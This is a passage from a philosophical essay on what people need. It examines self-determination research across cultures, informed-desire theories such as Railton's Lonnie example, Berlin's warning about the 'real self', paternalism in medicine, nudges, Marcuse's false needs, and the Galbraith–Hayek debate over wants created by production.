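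Deci and Ryan compare these needs to the need for food. If they are right, people suffer when these needs aren't met, whether or not they value what they are missing. On the rival view, people benefit mostly from what they or their culture have learned to value, so autonomy would matter more in Belgium than in China, and more to people who value it.

Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, including Deci and Ryan, tested both predictions in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2014). In a first study, 324 Chinese high-school students and 359 Belgian university students rated how well their lives met each need, how important the need was to them, and their self-esteem and depressive symptoms. Students one standard deviation higher in autonomy satisfaction scored 0.36 standard deviations higher in well-being, other measured things being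 equal. The figure for competence was 0.41. Relatedness had no separate association with well-being. The pattern was similar in both countries and did not detectably depend on how much a student valued the need.

The second study covered 1,051 university students in the United States, Belgium, China and Peru. On a common index of individualism, the United States scores 91 and Peru 16. Chen and colleagues used half the sample to develop a 24-item questionnaire and the other half to test the theory. They asked separately about satisfaction ("I feel capable at what I do") and frustration ("I feel pressured to do too many things"), since having little of something is different from having other people block it. They allowed for age, sex, family income and satisfaction with health and finances, and found these associations:

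| Need | Satisfaction of the need and life satisfaction | Satisfaction of the need and vitality | Frustration of the need and depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | no separate association | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The associations did not differ detectably between the four countries, or between students who wanted more of each need and students who didn't.

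This counts against the simple view that autonomy benefits only Westerners. The evidence that valuing a need makes no difference to the benefit of having it met is weaker. In the first study, the average importance rating for autonomy was 4.54 out of 5 in Belgium and 4.38 in China, so few students can have cared little about it. The Chinese students' answers to the autonomy questions were somewhat inconsistent with one another. In the second study, Chen and colleagues asked how much students would like certain *changes*, such as a life in which others no longer pressured them. A student who already has such a life may care a great deal about autonomy without wanting the change. The half of the sample used for the test also had only about 100 to 155 students per country, so the test could have missed a modest difference between countries.

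Chen and colleagues dropped questions that didn't work in the same way everywhere. Two of these caused problems in China, one about having "a real say" in the things one does and one about feeling free to do things one's own way. Dropping them makes the comparison fairer, but many people would hope that a need for autonomy entitles them to a real say. This is another case of Soper's dilemma, because a version of autonomy that works in every country may require less of employers and governments.

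### Larger surveys and a stricter test

Later studies used far larger samples. In *Basic psychological needs satisfaction*, Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to Chen's questionnaire from 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages. The questionnaire's structure held up partly or strongly across these groups, which suggests that people everywhere understand the questions in much the same way. This doesn't show whether meeting the needs does people good. *Needs and Well-Being Across Europe* provides some evidence on that question, using survey data from 48,550 people. In each of 27 countries, people whose needs were better met reported more happiness, life satisfaction and meaning and fewer symptoms of depression, even after allowing for socio-economic position.

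The strength of the association can still vary. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*, a comparison of older adults in China and France, found that competence was more closely tied to well-being in China. It did not find that autonomy mattered more in France, though one might have expected this. Ryan, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Need Supports in Education*, hold that the three needs are universally essential in education but that support for them varies with cultural and economic conditions. The management scholar Jason Shaw (2024), in *A cautionary tale*, objects that needs vary in importance between individuals, and advises against adopting the theory on a large scale to the exclusion of others. Both could be right. Everyone may need some company, but people differ in how much they need, so an employer who gives everyone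 the same amount will make some of them unhappy.

More basically, correlations are poor evidence of necessity. Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work*, point out that the usual statistical methods assume that satisfying one of the three needs can make up for not satisfying another. For example, extra competence could offset low autonomy in a worker's predicted well-being. But if autonomy really is a need, nothing else should make up for its absence.

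Ding and Kuvaas therefore used a different method, which can be pictured as a chart with a dot for each worker. The dot is further right the more autonomy the worker has, and higher the more energetic the worker feels. If autonomy is necessary for feeling energetic, the upper left corner should be empty, because no worker will have low autonomy and high energy. The size of the effect is the share of the chart that this empty corner takes up. Among 550 employees in Germany, it was between 25 and 28 per cent for each of the three needs when the outcome was energy at work, but only 11 or 12 per cent when the outcome was life satisfaction. Ding and Kuvaas also surveyed 417 British and American employees twice, two weeks apart, and found broadly similar support.

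Some of these results depend on very few people. Ding and Kuvaas removed up to three outliers from an analysis, and they also report the results with the outliers included. In the German sample, including them reduces the effect of competence on enjoyment of work from 21 per cent to 3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance. In the British and American sample, including a single person reduces the effect of autonomy on life satisfaction from 8 per cent to zero. That person may have answered by mistake. But if a need is something that nobody can thrive without, one contented person without autonomy is a counterexample, and leaving that person out is an awkward way to support the theory. Ding and Kuvaas defend a milder claim, that *almost* everyone who thrives has these needs met. This is more believable, and probably enough for a manager, but a particular employee may still be an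 exception.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Chen and colleagues measured everything at one time, and depression can make people feel incompetent and unloved as easily as those feelings can make them depressed. Some questions about needs overlap with questions about depression. A student who agrees that "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" is reporting both a frustrated need for competence and something close to a symptom of depression. Researchers may also be less likely to publish studies that find nothing. In *Why we need a living meta-analysis of self-determination theory*, Howard and Slemp (2025) hope to reduce this problem, among others, with a continually updated pool of results.

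Better data could solve all of these problems without settling the standard question. Psychologists can find out whether autonomy goes with vitality and life satisfaction, but saying that people *need* whatever these depend on is a further claim about what counts as doing well. Psychologists who work with the theory take harm into account when they consider additions to the list. The sense of doing good for others seems to raise well-being, but people who lack opportunities for it may not be worse off in the way that lonely people are, so these psychologists have so far kept it off the list of basic needs.

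### Needs that belong to one person

Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, argues that some needs arise from a particular person's commitments. Many people garden because they enjoy it and could happily take up something else, but a few are so dedicated that no other activity could replace it. Fardell holds that these few need to garden, and calls this a personal need.

The claim depends on a broad definition of categorical need. Fardell defines such a need as one that is necessary for its own sake, exists whether or not the person is aware of it, and doesn't go away when the person decides it should. The definition doesn't require a need to be universal or to give other people a duty to help. Fardell thinks theorists of justice have generalized these two features from the needs they care about to all categorical needs.

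An obvious objection to Fardell's view is that commitments are optional. A painter needs canvas and brushes to paint, but he may not need to be a painter. Frankfurt would say that a need like this is the painter's "own concoction". Miller once held a similar view, that people need whatever their plan of life requires, but gave it up because plans are too easy to change. Fardell agrees about plans and aims, but denies that commitments are like them. People often find themselves bound to a friend, a faith or a vocation that they never exactly chose, or that they chose once and can no longer give up at will.

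Fardell's evidence is how it feels to have a commitment. The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote of "practical necessity", the sense that one must do something, and Fardell observes that this can be quite gentle, as when someone feels they really must help a friend. The feeling can also be mistaken, since a person may feel bound by something that isn't a commitment, or have a commitment without realizing it. This makes commitments hard to tell apart from obsessions. Fardell says that people recognize a commitment as having authority over them, unlike a brute urge. But Tom, in Shaw's example, might be just as convinced after years of obsession with his nose that he ought to have the surgery.

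Fardell doesn't say that anyone else has to pay for personal needs, which removes much of the suspicion that they are special pleading. Personal needs matter more for deciding what would make up for a loss. Suppose the vet's bill that left Ruth short was for a dog she has had for eleven years. Doyal and Gough's list includes food, housing and economic security, but not pets. Max-Neef's table lists pets under affection, alongside friendships and family. That makes the dog one satisfier among several, and Daniel might reasonably point out that Ruth has plenty of friends. If Fardell is right and Ruth is committed to this dog, neither her friends nor another dog can replace it. Daniel still doesn't owe her the money for the vet, but if he draws up a budget that covers everything on the list and not the dog, he has left out something she needs.

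## What a person would want if better informed

Daniel could avoid leaving out Ruth's dog by starting from what Ruth wants instead of from a list. But some of her wants may rest on mistakes, such as a belief that next month will be cheaper than this one. According to informed-desire theories, what is good for a person is what that person would want with full information and clear reasoning. This standard is meant to keep what is personal about wants and remove the mistakes. Daniel appealed to it when he said Ruth would want a budget if she looked at her bank statements with a clear head.

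Informed-desire theories are about what is good for someone, which covers more than needs. A well-informed Ruth might want a better seat at the theatre, but nobody would say she needs one. Still, any account that ties need to harm requires some view of what makes a life go well or badly. Colton's definition doesn't specify one, and an informed-desire theory can provide it. Ruth could then be wrong about what she needs, judged by what she would want if better informed rather than by anyone else's values.

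### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986) gives the best-known example in *Moral Realism*. Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with his homesickness.

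Railton gets from Lonnie's craving to Lonnie's good in four steps:

1. Start with Lonnie as he is, with his tastes, his body and his circumstances.
2. Give him unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Railton calls the result Lonnie-Plus.
3. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were back in Lonnie's position.
4. Find the facts about Lonnie and his circumstances that lead Lonnie-Plus to his answer. Those facts make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

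The question in step 3 is about Lonnie because he and Lonnie-Plus have different interests. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information he could need, but he might well want Lonnie to ask a pharmacist. He also takes Lonnie's tastes into account. He knows exactly how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear fluids and what will happen if Lonnie goes on without them.

Railton compares step 4 to radioactive decay. Suppose an ideally informed physicist would put the chance of a certain rate of decay in a lump of uranium at one in five. The physical facts make the chance one in five, not the physicist's opinion, and they also explain that opinion. In the same way, Lonnie-Plus's wish is a sign of what is good for Lonnie, while the state of Lonnie's body, his tastes and the effects of the available drinks make it good for him.

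Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same condition but happens to want clear fluids. Tad drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Each did what he wanted, so the difference must lie in how well their wants matched their interests. Tad's recovery doesn't depend on whether he knew about dehydration or was just lucky, and believing that milk was good for him wouldn't help Lonnie. People can learn from such results. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that if Lonnie happened to drink clear fluids and recovered, he might come to want them the next time he felt ill, perhaps without ever working out why.

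On this account, what is good for one person can be quite different from what is good for another, and several ways of living can tie for best for the same person. Some people's good may even include things the rest of us find repulsive. Railton accepts this. He thinks we can call a cruel desire immoral, but that it would be wishful thinking to assume nobody could flourish by satisfying one.

Railton also explains why Lonnie should care what Lonnie-Plus thinks. People who want something but doubt that it is good for them usually suspect that they know too little about it, or that they are captivated by one striking feature of it. Their doubt would ease if they learned that, knowing everything, they would still want themselves to want it. Learning the opposite would deepen the doubt, though the desire might persist.

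### Brandt's version

Railton drew on the philosopher Richard Brandt, though he feared that Brandt would find much of the result wrong-headed. Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, which a person could at least partly carry out. The person vividly and repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, and nobody may influence the outcome with rewards, prestige or words of praise and blame. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would die out. Lonnie, for example, might picture his stomach cramps every time he craved milk and see whether the craving faded.

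Brandt limits the test to available information, so it gives odd results when nobody knows the relevant facts. If no doctor yet knew that milk was bad for dehydrated people, Lonnie's craving for it could pass the test, although the milk would make him just as ill. The philosopher Don Loeb objected that such a limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of the day.

Brandt also asks which of a person's desires would survive the process, whereas Railton asks what the informed self would want for the uninformed one. These questions can have different answers in a case of addiction. If a man thought about the effects of heroin every morning for a year and still craved it as much as ever, his craving would pass Brandt's test. On Railton's account, his informed self may feel the same craving but want the actual man to be rid of it, and in that case the craving isn't a guide to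 what he needs.

Brandt's version is easier to check. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* quotes him as wanting to "keep some touch with reality", so that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". The book correctly objects that this is still a claim about something that hasn't happened. But it is much easier to test than a claim about what Lonnie would want if he were omniscient, because he can spend a week thinking about stomach cramps and nobody can make him omniscient.

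### Can one person compare every life?

Lonnie is choosing between two drinks, but a complete theory of a person's good must also cover larger choices, such as whether to enter a convent or join the navy. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable", mainly because of larger choices like these.

His argument starts from the premise that nobody can judge how good a life would be for them without knowing what it would be like to live it. Descriptions can't fully convey this, so the informed self must somehow have had the experience. But if she lives the possible lives one after another and remembers them all, her earlier lives will affect how she experiences the later ones. After twenty years at sea, she can't find out what it is like to have spent her whole life in one convent and known little else.

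Suppose instead that she forgets each life before she starts the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. She then has a collection of conflicting judgments, since she may have pitied sailors when she was a nun and nuns when she was a sailor. Sobel sees no reason to expect that she could combine these into one correct verdict, or that she would reach the same verdict whenever someone asked her.

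The philosopher Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it by comparing choosing an ice cream flavour with choosing how to live. Choosing peach over liquorice doesn't change your tastes, but someone deciding whether to live in close sympathy with other people or in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely to suit each life that no independent personality remained to prefer one of them.

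Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information. A theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, and then nobody would have to be a chameleon. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

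Another reply is that the informed self doesn't have to be infallible. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that Sobel's case depends on demanding a judge who never errs, and that any moral system would fail by that standard. People do compare some lives with confidence. One reader of Gwern's essay imagines Alice, who lives for a day and spends it reading a good book, and Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Most of us can rank the two without experiencing Bob's day. Easy cases like this don't show that hard ones have answers, but another reader suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would choose one life and some the other, we can say that neither life is better for that person. The account doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness doesn't have to classify every head.

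This seems reasonable for the convent and the navy, and it does little to weaken ordinary claims of need. Ruth can find out whether she would want a budget without living as a nun. The objection is more serious for Railton's larger ambitions. He hoped that a long series of small corrections, such as telling Lonnie about milk, would lead to Lonnie-Plus, provided that their order made no difference in the end. He admitted that this was "a big 'if'". Sobel's example of the sailor gives us a reason to think that the order can matter a great deal.

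### Which way of putting the facts?

Even small choices raise a problem that the philosopher J. David Velleman posed for Brandt in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988). Brandt wants people to represent the facts vividly, but people can represent the same facts in many ways, and different representations can affect their desires differently.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a knee operation. She will want it if her surgeon shows her a chart of how patients recover, but refuse it if the surgeon shows her a film of an operation. Neither contains anything false. More information won't settle which one to use, because the two could cover the same facts. So there may be no single answer to what she would want if informed.

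Showing a person both presentations of the facts often works, especially when she can see that her reaction came from the presentation. A patient who hears that nine in ten operations succeed, and then that one in ten fails, can notice that both statements describe the same risk and ask herself whether it is worth taking. But somebody still has to decide which she sees first and for how long, and for some people that may be enough to change their decision.

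A more cautious reply is to count only the desires she would have under every reasonable presentation, and to accept that otherwise there is no fact about what she would want. This limits what the theory can establish but avoids overstating it. A surgeon who tells her "you'd want this if you understood it" would have to mean that she'd want it however anyone reasonably explained it. That will often be true of setting a broken leg, but much less often of an operation that trades some pain now for some mobility later.

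### Is the informed self still the same person?

Rosati's other objection is that something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about, and her informed self may care about different things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how uncomfortable this makes them, her informed self must be able to empathize with them, but the woman herself can't. The informed self may then want her to be more tactful. It isn't obvious why this should move her, just as it isn't obvious why someone who hates chocolate should order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

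Railton has a good answer about the pie. He asks what the informed self would want if she were in the actual woman's position, and an informed self who loves chocolate would know that the actual woman hates it. This answer is less helpful with the friends, because the woman's lack of empathy is part of her position, and the dispute is about whether she would be better off with more empathy. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are already part of her motivations. If the woman would like to be a better friend, her informed self's advice reflects something she cares about. If she has no such ideal, perhaps tact would be good only for her friends.

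Sobel had a more extreme worry, that an informed self used to perfect knowledge might find the actual person's life so limited that death would be better. A reader's comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* attributes this worry to the way people judge gains and losses relative to their current position. A millionaire who has to live on an ordinary salary may feel ruined, although plenty of people are content with one. An adviser who could predict how the actual person would experience life wouldn't have to judge it as a loss relative to its own position. Railton concedes that an informed self might be unable to set its own desires aside entirely, but he treats this as a measurement problem, since even asking people about their preferences tends to change those preferences.

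Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, would give the adviser much less authority. He holds that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. This rightly stops an imaginary expert from telling a contented gardener that he is wasting his time. But people can also be poor judges of the lives they are leading. Another comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that a person on heroin may think taking it is an excellent idea, but that this is no reason to supply it.

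### Why improve the wants at all?

The philosopher David Enoch, whom one of Gwern's readers quotes in a comment, asked why informed-desire theorists look to the desires a person would have if better informed rather than the ones the person has. Checking that your watch has a good battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no reason to check. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good, it is unclear why a better-informed person's wants should count for more. If something else makes it good, informed wants are only a good way to detect it.

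In Lonnie's case, Railton can say that the desires of Lonnie-Plus, his better-informed self, are an instrument for finding out what Lonnie needs. But then we could just as well drop Lonnie-Plus and say that Lonnie needs water because he is dehydrated, as a harm theorist would. One of Gwern's readers similarly proposes that we study the facts behind informed desires directly and stop relying on the desires. Railton hoped that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs would make the imaginary person unnecessary.

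Still, something has to determine why Lonnie's dehydration matters to what is good for him and the number of hairs on his head doesn't. Railton can say that an informed Lonnie would care about one and not the other. But then Lonnie's informed concerns do more than indicate what is good for him, and Enoch's question applies again, in a milder form. A plausible answer is that people usually want things under some description, such as "a drink that will settle my stomach". Information helps because it shows whether the thing fits the description, and so whether they would get what they wanted.

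The distinction also determines how much it matters that a perfect adviser is hard to imagine. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses a proposal that an AI should estimate what people would want if they knew more. In an example from the comments, someone is about to drink from a glass that contains bleach. The AI knows about the bleach and can infer that the person would want water. Here the informed self's preferences are only evidence of what the person values, and imperfect evidence can still be useful. If those preferences *made* things good, they could not be mistaken, and it would matter much more if no such self could exist.

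Zhuang argues that Railton's account fails for things that are good in themselves. David, another miserable traveller, wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music would be good for him in itself. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell that an informed David would want him to go, and finds every answer unsatisfactory:

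- If we can't tell without already knowing that music is good for David, the account may be circular.
- If we can tell because David is already a fan, his good depends on his state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that.
- If we can tell because David would become a fan once he was informed, the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, has no reason to go.

The charge of circularity seems to mix up the standard question and the knowledge question. Railton is trying to explain what makes music good for David, and he could be right even if nobody but an informed David could discover that it is. Zhuang anticipates this reply and answers that David's good would then rest on personal desires that the account leaves unexplained. But David may never have been to a concert and still be the sort of person who would love one. That is already a fact about him, whatever his opinions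 about music. If only the process of informing him would make him that sort of person, then Zhuang is right that the festival has nothing to offer him as he is.

### Berlin and the "real self"

All these theories are about what a person *would* want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described what can happen when people forget the "would".

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) does not deny that one person can know another's needs better than that person does. He allows that it is possible, and at times justifiable, to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Anyone who coerces them for their own sake claims to know what they truly need better than they do. Berlin says this claim implies at most that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the coercer and understood their own interests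 equally well.

Berlin attacks the next step, in which the coercer announces that these people *already* want what he is forcing on them. They may be resisting with all their strength, but the coercer says that a "real" self inside them has chosen it, and that only this self's wishes deserve attention. On this view he isn't coercing them, and they are free even while they struggle. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. No protest can then count against the coercer, who can bully and torture people in the name of their real selves. He may also identify the real self with something larger than the person, such as a church, a race or a state.

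A doctor treating Lonnie could claim that clear fluids would be good for him, that he would want them if he knew he was dehydrated, or that deep down he wants them now. Railton supports only the first two claims, since his example depends on Lonnie wanting milk. If the doctor pours the milk away, she is overriding Lonnie's wish, which she may or may not be able to justify, but if she believes the third claim, she will think there is nothing to justify.

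Sometimes, though, an onlooker can appeal to what a person already wants. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. Mill thought we could seize him without any real infringement of his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. This differs from the view Berlin attacked because we don't need a hidden self to explain the man's desire. If we asked him, he would say he wanted to stay dry. Lonnie would likewise agree that he wants to settle his stomach. But neither man has agreed to everything that would serve his aim. Mill added that if the bridge were only risky, we should warn a competent adult and let him decide whether to cross.

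In a 1962 television interview, published alongside the drafts of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that human beings must have certain things they need, such as security and peace, whether they want them or not. He added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". So he accepted that needs can sometimes justify overriding people's wants. He objected to pretending that nobody's wants had been overridden, because this presents a claim about people's needs as if it were their permission.

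### Whose standard is it?

Someone can accept Berlin's warning and still think it is better to hold people to their own values than to anyone else's. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe explains the difference with two patients.

A Jehovah's Witness has refused blood products on religious grounds, but the physician gives them anyway during an operation, partly for the patient's own good, because society regards such religious beliefs as mistaken. Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism because the standard comes entirely from outside the patient.

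The other patient, Mr. R., is a 42-year-old married father of three. A horse threw him, leaving him paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator for the rest of his life. A few days after the accident, with his mental capacities intact, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks the doctors to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had thought about exactly this kind of accident and told his wife that nothing mattered more to him than her and the children, and that he would always rather stay alive, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by. This is internal paternalism because it appeals to Mr. R.'s own values.

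Ben-Moshe includes both the "true self" and the "ideal self" under a person's own values. The true self is a fairly stable core of values that are most deeply the person's own. The evidence for it is mostly in the past, like Mr. R.'s remark to his wife. The ideal self is what the person would value with a fuller imagination or more consistent views. If Mr. R. asked the doctors to disconnect him as soon as possible but also said that he most values seeing his son get married next year, this would suggest that he hasn't finished making up his mind. The ideal self resembles Lonnie-Plus but is much less demanding.

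A patient might reasonably ask why unwanted treatment should be any less offensive because his true self would prefer it. Ben-Moshe replies that it matters whether the patient could come to accept this standard by reasoning from his present point of view, rather than only after a hammer blow to the head or some other non-rational conversion. This limits the intern's argument. If Mr. R. discusses the matter at length and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. People who appeal to Berlin's "real self" never have to make that concession, so the limit is a considerable improvement.

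The evidence about Mr. R. is mixed. In one way he is better informed than he was two years ago, because he was only imagining paralysis then and is living with it now. But he has lived with it for only a few days and doesn't know how he will feel in a year. An informed-desire theorist would want him to have both kinds of knowledge. That favours waiting for a while, but it doesn't make his old remark decisive.

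A patient's true self can also be a reason against medical treatment. Ben-Moshe says that if a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agreed to accept blood, the change would give us some reason to question whether the choice was fully autonomous. That may be a good reason to ask him about it, but if doctors withheld the blood because of it, he could die for values he had just given up. People do change their minds, and it is understandable to do so when facing death. Ben-Moshe grants that core values can change, and that a doctor may be projecting his own values onto a patient. Medical training does little to prevent this. Doctors would need to know the patient well, or ask people who do.

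Ben-Moshe's language sometimes comes close to what Berlin feared, as when he says that internal paternalism protects what people "really" value and that the true self has the authority to approve it. But he still calls it paternalism because it limits the patient's liberty, though he argues that it can make Mr. R. more autonomous by protecting him from a choice that isn't fully his own. Berlin would probably say that Mr. R. has lost some freedom and may have gained something else worth having.

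### Nudges and the inner chooser

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a similar standard into public policy. They recommend nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or making it much more costly. The aim is to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves", a phrase that Ben-Moshe quotes.

Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria. Customers are more likely to take food they see first, so whoever arranges the counter affects what they eat. The manager can't avoid this, because something has to come first. Thaler and Sunstein think she may as well choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment, perhaps by putting the fruit before the cake.

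It isn't obvious which of a customer's judgments should count. At breakfast he may intend to eat less sugar, at the counter he may prefer cake, and in the afternoon he may be glad he took the fruit, though the nudge itself may have changed what he thinks. Ben-Moshe complains that Thaler and Sunstein overlook the difference between helping people achieve their present aims and correcting those aims. If the customer has already resolved to give up sugar, the manager is helping him do so. If he just likes cake, she has to show that he would want something else if he were better informed.

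Thaler and Sunstein describe good choices as those people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. This is more or less the Lonnie-Plus test applied to choosing lunch. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this standard assumes a rational chooser inside each person, with consistent preferences that human psychology prevents the person from acting on. They see no good psychological reason to believe this inner chooser exists.

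A customer who chooses whichever he sees first, the cake or the fruit, illustrates their objection. He knows what both are and how they affect his health, and he hasn't reasoned badly. He feels more like having cake when the cake comes first. Even if we gave him all the information and intelligence we like, his preference might still depend on the order of the trays. Velleman's problem about how facts are presented therefore also arises for how options are presented.

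Sunstein has replied that people often have clear aims before anyone nudges them. A driver who uses a satnav already knows where she wants to go, and many smokers would welcome help with giving up. Such help makes people better off by their own standards, and we can see this without believing in an inner chooser. This is a good defence of many nudges, but not of one aimed at a customer who has no settled view about cake.

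Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure how well off people are while allowing for their errors. The economist Douglas Bernheim defends it in a way that also avoids relying on the inner chooser. Roughly, he would set aside the choices people make when they demonstrably misunderstand their options, and treat the remaining choices as the best guide to their welfare. If a customer picks fruit over cake however the manager arranges them, Bernheim would count fruit as better for him, but if the customer's choice changes with the arrangement, Bernheim wouldn't rank the two.

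That seems right, but it gives the manager less than she may have hoped for. She can't tell the undecided customer that he is better off with fruit as judged by himself. She could still put the fruit first because it is healthier, but she would then be relying on a general view of what people need, which she would have to defend. Lonnie's case is easier because, once he understands what milk will do to him, he will presumably reach for the water even if the milk is nearer.

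## Wants formed by deprivation, habit or advertising

Most of a person's wants remain after their factual mistakes are corrected, and some of these can still look suspect because of how they were formed. A man may know everything about a car and want it only because his neighbour has one. A woman who has always gone without a doctor may never have thought of asking for one. Critics of consumer society and writers on poverty have both argued that what such people want is poor evidence of what they need. If they are right, a want's history could sometimes be reason enough to discount it.

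### True and false needs

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse makes the boldest argument of this kind in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He was writing about rich industrial societies in which workers had cars and hi-fi sets and, he thought, no longer wished to change anything. He uses "need" for whatever people feel they must have, so many of the needs he discusses are really wants.

He begins by claiming that powerful social interests implant some needs in people. He calls these needs false and says they keep toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice going. He thinks they include most of the needs people feel to relax, have fun and buy what advertisements show them.

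Marcuse also argues that satisfying a false need doesn't make it the person's own. A worker may love his car, and even see himself in it, but his need for it remains the product of a society that represses him. Marcuse accepts that the worker is enjoying himself, but calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness" because the enjoyment keeps people from seeing what is wrong with their society and what they could do about it.

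Marcuse argues that individuals must decide for themselves which needs are false, but only "in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. As long as others indoctrinate and manipulate them, their answer isn't their own. He adds that no tribunal has the right to decide for them in the meantime, and that any such tribunal would be reprehensible. He admits that this leaves open how people under such effective control could free themselves.

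For Marcuse, a need is false because of both its origin and the harm it does. He thinks society has always shaped human needs beyond the biological level, and he expects liberation to replace one system of preconditioning with another, so true needs can come from society too. False needs help to keep people in toil and misery, and one could object to that harm wherever the needs came from.

It is hard to see who could distinguish true needs from false ones. In *Needs*, a short survey of Marxist writing on the subject, Max Feldman notes that people can't decide which needs are true unless they can find out without being manipulated. Marcuse applied the distinction to other people's amusements, but if indoctrination goes "down to their very instincts", he needs to explain how he escaped it.

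Marcuse can answer part of this. His ban on tribunals concerns authority, and a critic without any authority can still argue for an opinion. The critic can start with the vital needs for food, clothing and housing, which he holds have an unqualified claim to be met at whatever level the society could attain. Nobody has to examine people's instincts to find out whether a rich country leaves some of them homeless.

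A typist's wish for a hi-fi set is different. Marcuse thinks she can judge it once she is free, but he gives no independent way to tell when she is. If wanting the hi-fi proves that she isn't free, nothing she says can count in favour of that want. Marcuse refuses to let anyone coerce her, which Berlin would have welcomed, but he gives her protests no more weight than the coercers Berlin described would.

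The philosopher Agnes Heller, whom Feldman also discusses, offers critics a better starting point. She thought capitalist societies produce but cannot satisfy "radical needs", such as needs for creative activity and community. A critic who starts from these needs can appeal to a dissatisfaction people already feel, and people can tell the critic if they don't feel it.

### Wants that production creates

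In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that wants can't justify production if production creates them. He was disputing a common assumption among economists that a rich society should keep producing more because its members want more.

Galbraith did not think a strange origin was enough to discredit a want. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash, we would have every reason to applaud his search for these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

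Galbraith held that production creates wants passively when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively through advertising. In a later edition he put total spending on advertising in 1987 at about $110 billion. He also argued that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so a want that advertisers can talk people into can't be very urgent. He concluded that we can no longer assume people are better off when a society produces more. A household might want ten things and have eight, then after years of growth want twelve and have ten, which leaves it still two short.

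In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Hayek (1961), an economist and defender of free markets, accepted that people learn most of their wants and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he argued that if learned wants were unimportant, all of human culture would be too. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not, in Galbraith's phrase, "original with himself". Schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature, and few people would say that poetry is worthless to a pupil because a teacher got her to like it.

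Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each firm tries to, but it competes with other firms and with the example set by its customers' friends. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what consumers would want. How far one party can deliberately determine another's wants is a separate question from whether wants are learned.

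Hayek is right that a want can matter without being original. Galbraith's hungry man is also a misleading example, because somebody does have to tell the child about zinc, and her need for it is no less real. But Hayek doesn't fully answer the point about demons, which is whether a person is better off having a want and satisfying it than never having the want. A pupil who learns to love Austen has gained something, but the household that now wants twelve things may not have.

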